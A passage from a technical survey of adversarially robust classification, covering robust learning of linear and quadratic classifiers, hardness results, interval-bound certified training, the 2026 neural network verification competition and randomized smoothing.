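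The gap widens with the number of coordinates d, because the corners of an l_infinity ball are √d times as far from the centre as its faces. For a classifier with equal weights on the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image, an l_infinity change of 0.031 can change the score as much as an l_2 change of about 1.7.

The formula also shows why a single run of RERM is enough here, without a vote. If the weights are scaled so that ||w||_q = 1, the classifier makes a robust error on (x, y) when w·(yx) ≤ ε. This condition is a linear rule applied to the point yx, with a cut-off of ε instead of 0. The possible patterns of robust errors therefore have VC dimension at most d + 1, the VC dimension of linear rules with a cut-off. In the class that no proper learner can robustly learn, the variety of robust errors was unlimited.

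### Robust fitting with the ellipsoid method

If some linear classifier makes no robust errors on the training set, RERM has to find weights w with y(w·z) > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x). *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gave an efficient algorithm for this when U(x) is an l_infinity ball. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel et al., 2020) extended it to a much broader family of perturbation sets.

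Each altered input z imposes a condition that rules out half of all possible weight vectors. The acceptable vectors, which satisfy every condition, form a convex set because any weighted average of two acceptable vectors is also acceptable. There are infinitely many conditions, but the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for finding a point in a convex set, needs only one violated condition at each step.

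1. Start with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain acceptable weights, and let w be its centre.
2. Attack w on every training example. If no attack succeeds, output w.
3. If an attack finds a z with y(w·z) ≤ 0, discard the half of the ellipsoid that this z rules out.
4. Enclose the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeat from step 2 with its centre.

In the earlier example with l_infinity changes of 0.6, the attack on w = (3, −1) returns z = (0.4, 1.6). The new condition is 0.4w_1 + 1.6w_2 > 0, which excludes (3, −1) but allows (1, 1), whose worst-case margin is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8.

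The loop takes on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the weights and inputs. Like adversarial training, it alternates between attacking and updating, but its attack always finds an adversarial example if one exists. For l_p balls, the margin formula gives the worst z in one pass over the weights.

For other convex perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues assume a separation oracle. Given x and a point z, this routine either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a flat boundary with z on one side and U(x) on the other. The attack then runs the ellipsoid method a second time to look for a point in U(x) that w mislabels. In principle, the approach also works for sets that aren't convex. A linear classifier that is right on all of U(x) is also right on every average of its points, so the algorithm can replace U(x) with its convex hull, the set of all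 such averages. This could cover rotations and translations of images, provided that an efficient separation oracle is available for the convex hull.

Montasser and colleagues proved that any fast procedure for deciding whether a linear classifier is robust at x can be turned into a fast approximate separation oracle for U(x). To test a point z, the oracle searches for a linear rule that labels all of U(x) +1 and z −1. Such a rule exists only if z is outside U(x), and the given procedure can check whether a candidate rule labels all of U(x) correctly. If U(x) has no fast approximate separation oracle, then even checking whether a given linear classifier is robust at x is hard.

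The 2020 paper guarantees good performance on new inputs when U(x) has the same symmetric convex shape around every x. Montasser's bagging removes this restriction but requires on the order of d + log(1/δ) runs of the ellipsoid method, since d* = d here.

### Random errors in the labels

All this assumes that some linear classifier fits the training set perfectly. One wrong label can make the ellipsoid method discard the best weights in its first round. Montasser and colleagues therefore used a different method for random label noise, in which each label is independently wrong with the same probability η < 1/2.

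The method minimizes a loss that depends on the margin s = y(w·x), for inputs and weights of size at most 1:

loss(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/ε) if s ≤ ε,
loss(s) = λ(1 − s/ε) if s > ε.

With λ = 0 this is the hinge loss, a standard choice that is zero once the margin reaches ε. Label noise distorts the hinge loss. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and w classifies some input correctly with a margin of 10ε. The loss is 0 when the label is right, but a wrong label makes the margin −10ε and the loss 11, so the average loss is 1.1. An input exactly on the boundary has a loss of only 1, so the hinge loss favours weights that leave the input unprotected.

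With λ = 0.1, the average loss at a margin of 10ε is 0.1 × 9.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.18. The slopes on the two sides cancel, so the average loss is also 0.18 at every other margin of at least ε. An input on the boundary has an average loss of 0.9. The loss now penalizes exactly the inputs that lack the required margin. Montasser and colleagues set λ slightly above η and minimize the average loss with mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. Because the loss is convex, mirror descent gets close to the true minimum.

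The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). The learned classifier errs on at most a share η of the noisy labels, plus a small amount that the user chooses. This is almost as good as the correct classifier, which itself disagrees with a share η of these labels. The guarantee holds for a radius slightly smaller than ε, which can be any fixed fraction of ε below 1.

### Arbitrary errors in the labels

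The cancellation fails if an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, or if no linear classifier fits the data well. In this agnostic setting, finding a classifier nearly as good as the best linear one is computationally intractable. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, relaxed the goal in two ways. They measured the learned classifier's robust risk at a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.9ε, and allowed that risk to be as high as a small factor, such as 1.1, times the best robust risk at radius ε, plus a small constant.

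The algorithm relies on an online learner, which processes one example at a time and updates its weights after each mistake. A margin too small for the reduced radius also counts as a mistake. If some linear classifier has a margin above ε on every example in the sequence, the online learner makes at most M mistakes. The algorithm starts with an empty list, runs the online learner on it to get weights, and collects the training examples on which those weights fail. With probability 1/2, it then stops and outputs the current weights. Otherwise, it adds a random one of the collected examples to the list and runs the online learner again.

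Adding an example that the best classifier gets wrong could mislead the online learner. But as long as the current weights make more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best classifier, at least one in eleven of their errors must be on an example that the best classifier gets right. Each round therefore goes well with probability at least 1/40, allowing for the random decision to stop. After at most M + 1 good rounds, the online learner can make no more mistakes, so the weights must be good. All rounds go well with probability at least 40^−(M+1), so the algorithm can start over about 40^(M+1) times and keep the best result.

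The running time is thus exponential in M, and M depends on the perturbation set. For l_2 changes it is of the order of 1/ε², however many coordinates there are. For l_infinity changes it is of the order of (log d)/ε². Apart from polynomial factors, the running times are

l_2: 2^O(1/ε²), and l_infinity: d^O(1/ε²).

The factor log d comes from the many ways in which a classifier can concentrate its weight. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label equals one unknown coordinate. In each round, an opponent can present an input on which half the remaining candidate coordinates are +1, then declare the learner's prediction wrong. This halves the candidates, so with 3,072 coordinates the opponent can force 11 mistakes. A classifier that copies one coordinate keeps the same prediction under any l_infinity change below 1. If the inputs are scaled to have length 1, as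 in the l_2 setting, every coordinate has magnitude 1/√d, and the same classifier is robust only to l_2 changes below 1/√d. The opponent therefore can't use this strategy at a fixed l_2 radius when d is large.

If every hidden constant is 1, the two expressions are about 10^30 and 10^349 for ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, so even the l_2 algorithm is practical only for large radii.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can do much better for l_infinity changes, assuming the gap exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis conjectures that an algorithm needs exponential time to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT logical formulas from those in which every assignment violates some fixed fraction of the clauses. The proof starts from a puzzle with k variables, each of which takes one of many values. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves the puzzle much faster than trying all combinations.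 The proof then encodes the puzzle as a learning problem with a radius of about 1/√k. The number of combinations is exponential in k, and k is about 1/ε², which gives the exponent in d^O(1/ε²). An earlier paper by the same three, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), proves a matching bound for l_2.

Both papers leave open whether an improper learner could be much faster. The l_infinity bound also applies only to learners that keep almost the full radius and have less than twice the best possible error, so a fast algorithm that gives up 90% of the radius would not contradict it.

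### Quadratic classifiers

Hardness can come from the attack step as well as from wrong labels. A quadratic classifier, or degree-2 polynomial threshold function, computes its score from products of pairs of coordinates as well as single coordinates. Without an attacker, one can treat each product as a new coordinate and fit a linear classifier. Robust fitting is still a convex problem because the score is linear in the weights, but the attack step now requires maximizing a quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard.

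Awasthi and colleagues replaced the exact attack with an approximate one, in which each coordinate of the change is a vector of length at most ε instead of a number, and inner products of vectors replace products of coordinates. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently. It includes every real attack, so if its maximum leaves the prediction unchanged, the input has a certificate at radius ε.

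Otherwise, the algorithm converts the vectors back into numbers by projecting them onto a random direction. On average, the result does as much damage as the relaxed maximum, and a few repetitions find one that does at least that much. However, each coordinate of the change follows a normal distribution with standard deviation at most ε, and the largest of the d coordinates is typically of order ε√(log d). The attack may therefore exceed the original radius by a factor of order √(log d). Using this attack as its separation step, the ellipsoid method finds a quadratic classifier robust at radius ε/O(√(log d)), provided that a perfect one exists at radius ε.

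For 3,072 coordinates, √(log d) is about 2.8, a moderate loss. Assuming NP ≠ RP (roughly, that randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly), efficient learners that output a quadratic classifier can't avoid some loss. Awasthi and colleagues proved that the necessary factor grows at least like a small power of log d. If the learner has to keep the full radius, even finding a quadratic classifier with a robust risk somewhat below 1/4 is intractable. These results hold even when a perfect classifier exists. The class is ordinary, but the proof builds the training data from a hard optimization problem, placing about d² points so that the learner has to solve it.

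### A task that defeats statistical queries

These theorems may not apply to a learner that isn't restricted to linear or quadratic classifiers, just as the limits on proper learners don't apply to a majority vote. But the lower bound of Bubeck and colleagues for statistical query algorithms applies whatever the learner outputs.

Bubeck and colleagues start with two distributions on a line. In the simplest version, class A takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and class B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, as does the standard bell curve, but their closest values are 0.73 apart. More elaborate versions match the bell curve on the averages of the first m powers, with a gap of the order of 1/√m between the classes. Bubeck and colleagues blur these distributions slightly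 and place independent copies of them along k hidden directions in a space of d dimensions. Every other direction contains only bell-curve noise.

Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify the points robustly, because the classes lie about √(k/m) apart. But a statistical query algorithm receives only averages, and these look like averages over pure noise unless a query lines up with the hidden directions. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for these directions, and each query tests only a tiny fraction of them, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

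So far the task is hard even without an attacker. The last step adds one coordinate, which is 0 for class A and a small number ρ for class B. An ordinary learner can read the label from this coordinate. An attacker with a radius above ρ can erase the difference between the classes there, which leaves a robust learner with the original hard task.

The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Bubeck and colleagues believed that the task is also hard for other algorithms. They had some reason to, because in 2018 the only known problems with fast algorithms despite exponential lower bounds of this type involved linear equations over finite fields.

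### Hardness from cryptography

Cryptographic arguments establish hardness for all efficient algorithms, but they rely on a conjecture. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, gives an especially simple construction using a pseudorandom function F, which takes a secret key and a string x and returns one bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the outputs from coin flips.

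1. Let class 0 consist of random strings x followed by F(x), and class 1 of random strings followed by the opposite bit. Telling the classes apart means predicting F, which is infeasible without the key.
2. Encode each string with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the original after an attacker has flipped many of its bits. Someone with the key can now classify robustly by decoding the string, computing F(x) and comparing it with the last bit.
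3. Put the class label in front of each encoded string as one extra bit. Ordinary learning becomes trivial.
4. Let the attacker set this first bit to 0 in every input. The learner again has to predict F, so no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing.

The robust classifier in this task tolerates changes to one eighth of all bits, while the attacker needs to change only one bit. The amount of data is not the obstacle either, because a key of n bits allows 2^n candidate classifiers, and by the bound for finite lists, on the order of n examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time.

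The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography would be impossible without them. The earlier task of Bubeck and colleagues needs a stronger assumption, because it hides the classes with a particular random-number generator whose key is the pair of prime factors of a large number. A fast factoring algorithm would make that task easy. Degwekar and colleagues also noticed that the known efficient classifier with the key tolerates only a constant number of flipped bits once the label bit is added, a problem that an error-correcting code fixes.

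They also showed that robust classifiers can exist but all be too slow to run, no matter how much training is allowed. This happens if F is replaced with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute even on most inputs. This version needs no cryptographic assumption.

### Natural data

These hardness results all concern constructed tasks, not photographs or other natural data. Bubeck's and Degwekar's tasks both contain a fragile coordinate that reveals the label, along with a robust signal that looks like noise to anyone without the secret. Bubeck and colleagues considered extending their thesis to natural distributions the most important open question about it. They also considered the question difficult to state, because there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

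Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to think that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be found efficiently. They suppose that an efficient robust classifier exists for some task, but that one efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Applying this attack to examples from both classes produces two collections. The robust classifier can tell them apart, so they differ greatly, but no efficient algorithm that learns from examples can distinguish them. Any such pair is enough to build a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if pictures of cats and dogs turned out to be a source of cryptography, and they take this as a sign that the right algorithm exists but is still missing.

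The argument is suggestive, but it covers only an extreme kind of hardness, in which a single attack defeats all efficient learners. If different learners fail on different altered photographs, the argument yields no cryptography, and robust learning could still be intractable.

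## Training networks with interval bounds

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst attack in an l_p ball, so checking a prediction takes a single pass over the weights. Nobody has such a formula for neural networks with several layers. In the most common kind, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every result. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given box makes such a network produce a forbidden output.

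Verification is hard because a 3SAT formula can be turned into a network in such a way that anyone who can verify the network can also decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

- For a clause such as "a or not b or c", add a neuron that computes ReLU(b − a − c). If all inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
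- For each variable x, add two neurons that together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). The result is 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.

The network outputs the sum of all these results. The sum is never negative, and it reaches 0 only at an assignment that makes every clause true. So proving that it stays above 0 on the whole box means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random formulas in a similar way. The benchmark helps catch faulty verifiers because the right answers are known in advance.

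The NP-completeness of verification is a worst-case result, and the training method affects how hard a network is to verify. Adversarial training produces networks that are hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried to verify an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 42% accuracy under attack at the usual l_infinity limit of 8/255, or 0.031. With 1,000 seconds per image, they could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten test images. Certified training includes the result of a fast verifier in the training loss, with the aim of producing a network that is easy to verify.

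### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). For every neuron, it computes an interval that contains all values the neuron can take while the input stays in the l_infinity ball. At the input, each interval has the coordinate's value as its centre and the attacker's radius ε as its radius. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the centres μ and radii r into

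new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval. After the last layer, the lower end of the correct class's score minus the upper end of another class's score is a lower bound on the margin between them. If all these bounds are positive, the input has a certificate. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

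For a single layer, the radius is ε||w||_1, which is the exact formula for linear classifiers. The bounds become loose when there are more layers. Take a tiny network with the score

ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

that predicts +1 when the score is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), the score is 1. If the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.3, then x_1 + x_2 lies in [0.9, 2.1] and x_1 − x_2 lies in [−0.1, 1.1]. The ReLUs turn these into [0.9, 2.1] and [0, 1.1], so the interval for the score is [−0.2, 2.1]. This includes negative values and gives no certificate, but the prediction is in fact robust, as the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.4.

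To reach −0.2, x_1 would have to be 0.7 in the first ReLU and 1.3 in the second. IBP allows this because, once it has the two neurons' intervals, it ignores that both neurons depend on x_1. The extreme case is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. For x in [0.9, 1.1], each term has the interval [0.9, 1.1], so IBP gives the difference the interval [−0.2, 0.2]. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a deep network that was not trained for verification, the final intervals are usually much too wide to prove anything.

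### Training on an upper bound

Let m_i be the verifier's lower bound on the margin by which the correct class beats the wrong class i. At every allowed perturbation, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is then at most

log( 1 + sum over i of exp(−m_i) ).

The trainer can lower this expression by gradient descent, as with any other loss. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

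In 2018, Wong and Kolter trained networks in this way with a tighter verifier than IBP. It is based on a relaxation, which replaces the set of values a network can really produce with a larger set that is easier to search. The only neurons that need one are the undecided ones, whose input z can be either negative or positive. If z ranges from l to u, the relaxation allows any output h in a triangle:

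h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the resulting certificates are valid. The triangle relaxation contains every true output of the ReLU, and a linear layer maps a larger set to one that still contains all the true values. If the margins are positive everywhere in the larger set, they are positive for the real network.

In the tiny network, only the second ReLU is undecided, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. Its output is at most 0.917 × (x_1 − x_2 + 0.1), so the score is at least

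0.083 x_1 + 1.917 x_2 − 0.092.

The minimum of this expression over the box is 0.35, at x_1 = 0.7 and x_2 = 0.2. The relaxation gives a certificate where intervals failed because its bound is a formula in x_1 and x_2, so each coordinate must have the same value everywhere it appears.

Gowal and colleagues used plain intervals instead, also in 2018. To keep training stable, they raised the radius from 0 to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting the weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. This worked better than training with a tighter relaxation, although one would expect it to work worse. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the best methods for certified training against l_infinity changes still use intervals. For l_2 changes, smoothing and networks with a bounded Lipschitz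 constant are more effective.

### Why the loosest bounds train best

Jovanović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training. Their explanation, as Melis and colleagues summarize it, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimize. The verifier CROWN, for example, bounds an undecided ReLU from above by the same straight line as the triangle, and from below by a line az, where a is either 0 or 1 (*Certified but Private*, 2026). The standard rule sets a = 1 if u is larger than −l and a = 0 otherwise. If l is −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lowest point of the lower line drops from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, but gradient descent depends on small steps having small effects. With interval bounds, the same neuron's lower bound is 0 for both values of u.

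Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and others showing that IBP training also makes the trained network's interval bounds tighter, while training with other relaxations does not. A plausible explanation is that large terms that cancel, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), increase the interval loss even when they don't make the network less robust. IBP training therefore discourages cancellation, which gives the network less freedom to fit the data. This is probably one reason these networks have low clean accuracy.

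In principle, using interval bounds need not reduce accuracy. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a box and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every smaller box match the function's true range within the tolerance. So if some classifier with continuous scores is robust by a fixed margin, there is also a network that IBP can certify. But that network may be enormous, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find it. The same three researchers later proved that, for any radius below half the distance between the data points, there are data sets that no network with a single hidden layer can classify with interval certificates, even though robust classifiers for them exist.

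### Mixing attacks with intervals

Since 2023, the best results have come from combining interval bounds with adversarial training. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs an attack and then propagates a small box around the point that the attack found, instead of the whole ball. A smaller box means smaller interval errors. TAPS, by Mao and colleagues, splits the network in two and uses intervals for the first part and an attack for the second. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, simply adds the two losses:

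loss = (1 − α) × (loss at the attacked input) + α × (interval loss).

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure IBP training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls a loss expressive if it can move continuously between these extremes, and reports that this flexibility is crucial for good results.

For α below 1, the mixture may be smaller than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. The certificates remain valid because they come from running a verifier on the finished network, and training only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify. But interval bounds alone are often too loose for this final proof, in which case the user needs a stronger and slower verifier.

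AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Training then minimizes

(1 − α) × KL( teacher at x, student at attacked x ) + α × (interval loss of the student).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The student has to give the same probabilities for the attacked image as the teacher gives for the original. Melis and colleagues proved that the first term has the same gradient as the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

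Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "ship" and 10% to "lorry", the ideal difference between the student's two scores is log 8, or about 2.1. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss always falls as the difference grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, though they did not test this explanation separately. Using a teacher trained without attacks lowered certified accuracy slightly, from 35.8% to 35.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

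The table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10, in per cent. CC-Dist is a distillation method by De Palma that trains the student network to imitate the teacher's internal features instead of its output. SortNet is a non-ReLU network whose architecture guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does, measured in l_infinity distance.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
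|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At the smaller radius, mixing in attacks raised certified accuracy by about nine percentage points over pure IBP. At 8/255 the gain was about half a point, although clean accuracy improved by more. The gain was again large on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where AD-CERT reached 28.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255, compared with 19.8% for IBP and 18.2% for SortNet.

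Some of the apparent progress comes from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues point out that every method trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy, but papers usually report only one point on this tradeoff curve. They used an automatic search to trace the whole curve for each method. They found that older methods had often been poorly tuned and that recent advances were smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally best at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

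Networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the verification competition support this. At 2/255, one of them has 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's, and it was trained without a teacher. At 8/255, another has 57.2% clean and 35.5% certified accuracy. AD-CERT's certified accuracy there is 0.3 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower.

### Where the accuracy is lost

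At 8/255, the AD-CERT network classifies 53.69% of the test images correctly without attacks and 36.69% under attack, and the verifier certifies 35.84%. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from successful attacks. Failed proofs account for at most 0.85 points, so even a perfect verifier would leave the network below SortNet's 40.39%.

The adversarially trained teacher has 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under attack. To be verifiable, the student gives up almost 20 points of clean accuracy and 5 points of empirical robustness. The best adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, which are much larger, do better still.

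Verification matters more at small radii. At 2/255, AD-CERT's accuracy under attack is 3.3 points higher than its certified accuracy. At the same radius, the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the test images for a wider MTL-IBP network in the competition. That network's certified accuracy is 60.3%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6% because the timed-out images remain undecided.

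The weight α controls how much of the loss occurs at each stage. Melis and colleagues lowered it in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the intervals had too little influence to keep the network verifiable. The best α depends on the radius. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

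At 8/255, a training step of AD-CERT takes about three times as long as an ordinary one. The full training took 4.4 hours on part of a data-centre GPU, not counting the teacher, and certifying the test set took another ten hours. At 2/255, certification took three days.

### Branch and bound

These certificates come from α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines fast linear bounds with search. Melis and colleagues first attack each image, then try plain intervals and CROWN, and use slower methods only if both fail.

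The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. CROWN's line az is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z) for any slope a from 0 to 1, so the verifier can start with any slopes in that range and use gradient ascent to search for those that give the best final bound. Every step gives a valid bound, so the search can safely stop early.

If the best bound is still negative, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem in two. In one branch the neuron's input is at least 0, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the other it is at most 0, so the ReLU outputs 0. Neither branch needs a triangle for this neuron, which tightens the bounds. The verifier discards every branch with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest. If no branches remain, the input has a certificate. Splitting n undecided neurons can produce up to 2^n branches, so the running time can be exponential.

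The tiny network needs only one split. If x_1 − x_2 is at least 0, the score is (x_1 + x_2) − (x_1 − x_2) = 2x_2, which is at least 0.4. If x_1 − x_2 is at most 0, the score is x_1 + x_2, which is at least 0.9 anywhere in the box. The smaller of the two bounds, 0.4, is the exact minimum.

The bound of 0.9 ignores the condition that defines its branch, since x_1 = 0.7 and x_2 = 0.2 do not satisfy x_1 ≤ x_2. The β in the name refers to multipliers that bring such conditions into the bound. In this branch, adding β(x_1 − x_2) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the score, so the minimum of

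x_1 + x_2 + β(x_1 − x_2)

over the box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the expression is 2x_1, and the bound rises to 1.4, the true minimum in this branch. The verifier optimizes the multipliers by gradient ascent too. All this takes little more than the matrix operations that graphics processors are built for, so the verifier can work on many branches at once.

### The 2026 verification competition

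VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural network verifiers. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 programs on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Programs gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The best program on each benchmark received a score of 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

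α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and solved 3,164 instances. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, ahead of PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck was new, and its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. The 18 properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and Vibecheck proved 16.

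Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. Kaulen contributed 60 instances from six seven-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, all trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN proved 27 instances robust, found counterexamples for 11 and left 22 unsolved. Vibecheck also found 11 counterexamples but proved only 22 instances robust. A simple baseline that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting found 11 counterexamples and proved no instances robust.

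The instances were difficult by design. α,β-CROWN had run for 1,000 seconds on 18 of them without an answer, and had taken more than 100 seconds on another 18. The competition allowed an average of six minutes. Only 5% of runs had timed out on the complete test sets for the six networks, which contained 60,000 images in total. Difficulty depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the size of the network. Another benchmark in the competition makes old problems harder by rewriting each network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons.

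For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When programs disagree, the organisers check the counterexample, and if it is valid, the programs that reported a proof lose points. A false claim of robustness can therefore go unnoticed if no program finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 instances from small vision transformers, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances on which attacks succeed, and they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its result here needs confirmation.

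Another benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers hid where standard attacks rarely find them. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received one, which was its only penalty in the main track.

### Rounding errors

A verifier's proof usually treats the network as a function on exact real numbers. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs running the same network can therefore produce slightly different scores. If the proved margin is smaller than the rounding error, the certificate may be false for the network as it actually runs.

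The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. It can allow for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the bounds slightly looser but keeps them valid. PyRAT's developers state that their verifier is sound in this sense on CPUs, though not in its faster GPU mode.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the allowed input set, within a fixed tolerance. A network can be robust on the exact set and fail just beyond it, so one program could prove robustness while another submitted a counterexample, and both would be correct under the rules.

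Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and check the outputs. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any program that reported a proof loses points. If they violate it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found the counterexample still gets full points, but programs that reported a proof are not penalised. The rule makes results reproducible, but as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, and cases very close to the boundary may come out differently on another system.

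Eventually, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as they already do with counterexamples. *Certified but Private* develops a cryptographic version of such a proof for CROWN that lets a network's owner convince others that a bound is correct without revealing the weights. For each undecided ReLU, the owner must show that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the interval and that the slope of the lower line is allowed.

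## Randomized smoothing: certifying any classifier with noise

Certified training has mostly been limited to small networks and small images because it depends on a verifier that tracks bounds through every layer. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. The proof uses only how often the network predicts each class on these copies, so the network can have any size and design. But the user has to deploy the vote instead of the network itself, and accept a small chance that a certificate is false.

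### The theorem

Any classifier f can serve as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, and outputs the class that f is most likely to choose:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[ f(x + noise) = c ].

Lecuyer and others first proved an l_2 certificate for such a classifier, using tools from differential privacy, and Li and others improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best possible one. Suppose f chooses class A on at least a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. Then g outputs A at every input whose l_2 distance from x is less than

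R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an l_2 change of 1 can turn one value from black to white or shift a thousand values by about 8/255 each.

If the runner-up class has a share of at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This radius is larger when several classes split the remaining votes, but most implementations set q = 1 − p, which gives the first formula.

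### The worst base classifier is a half-space

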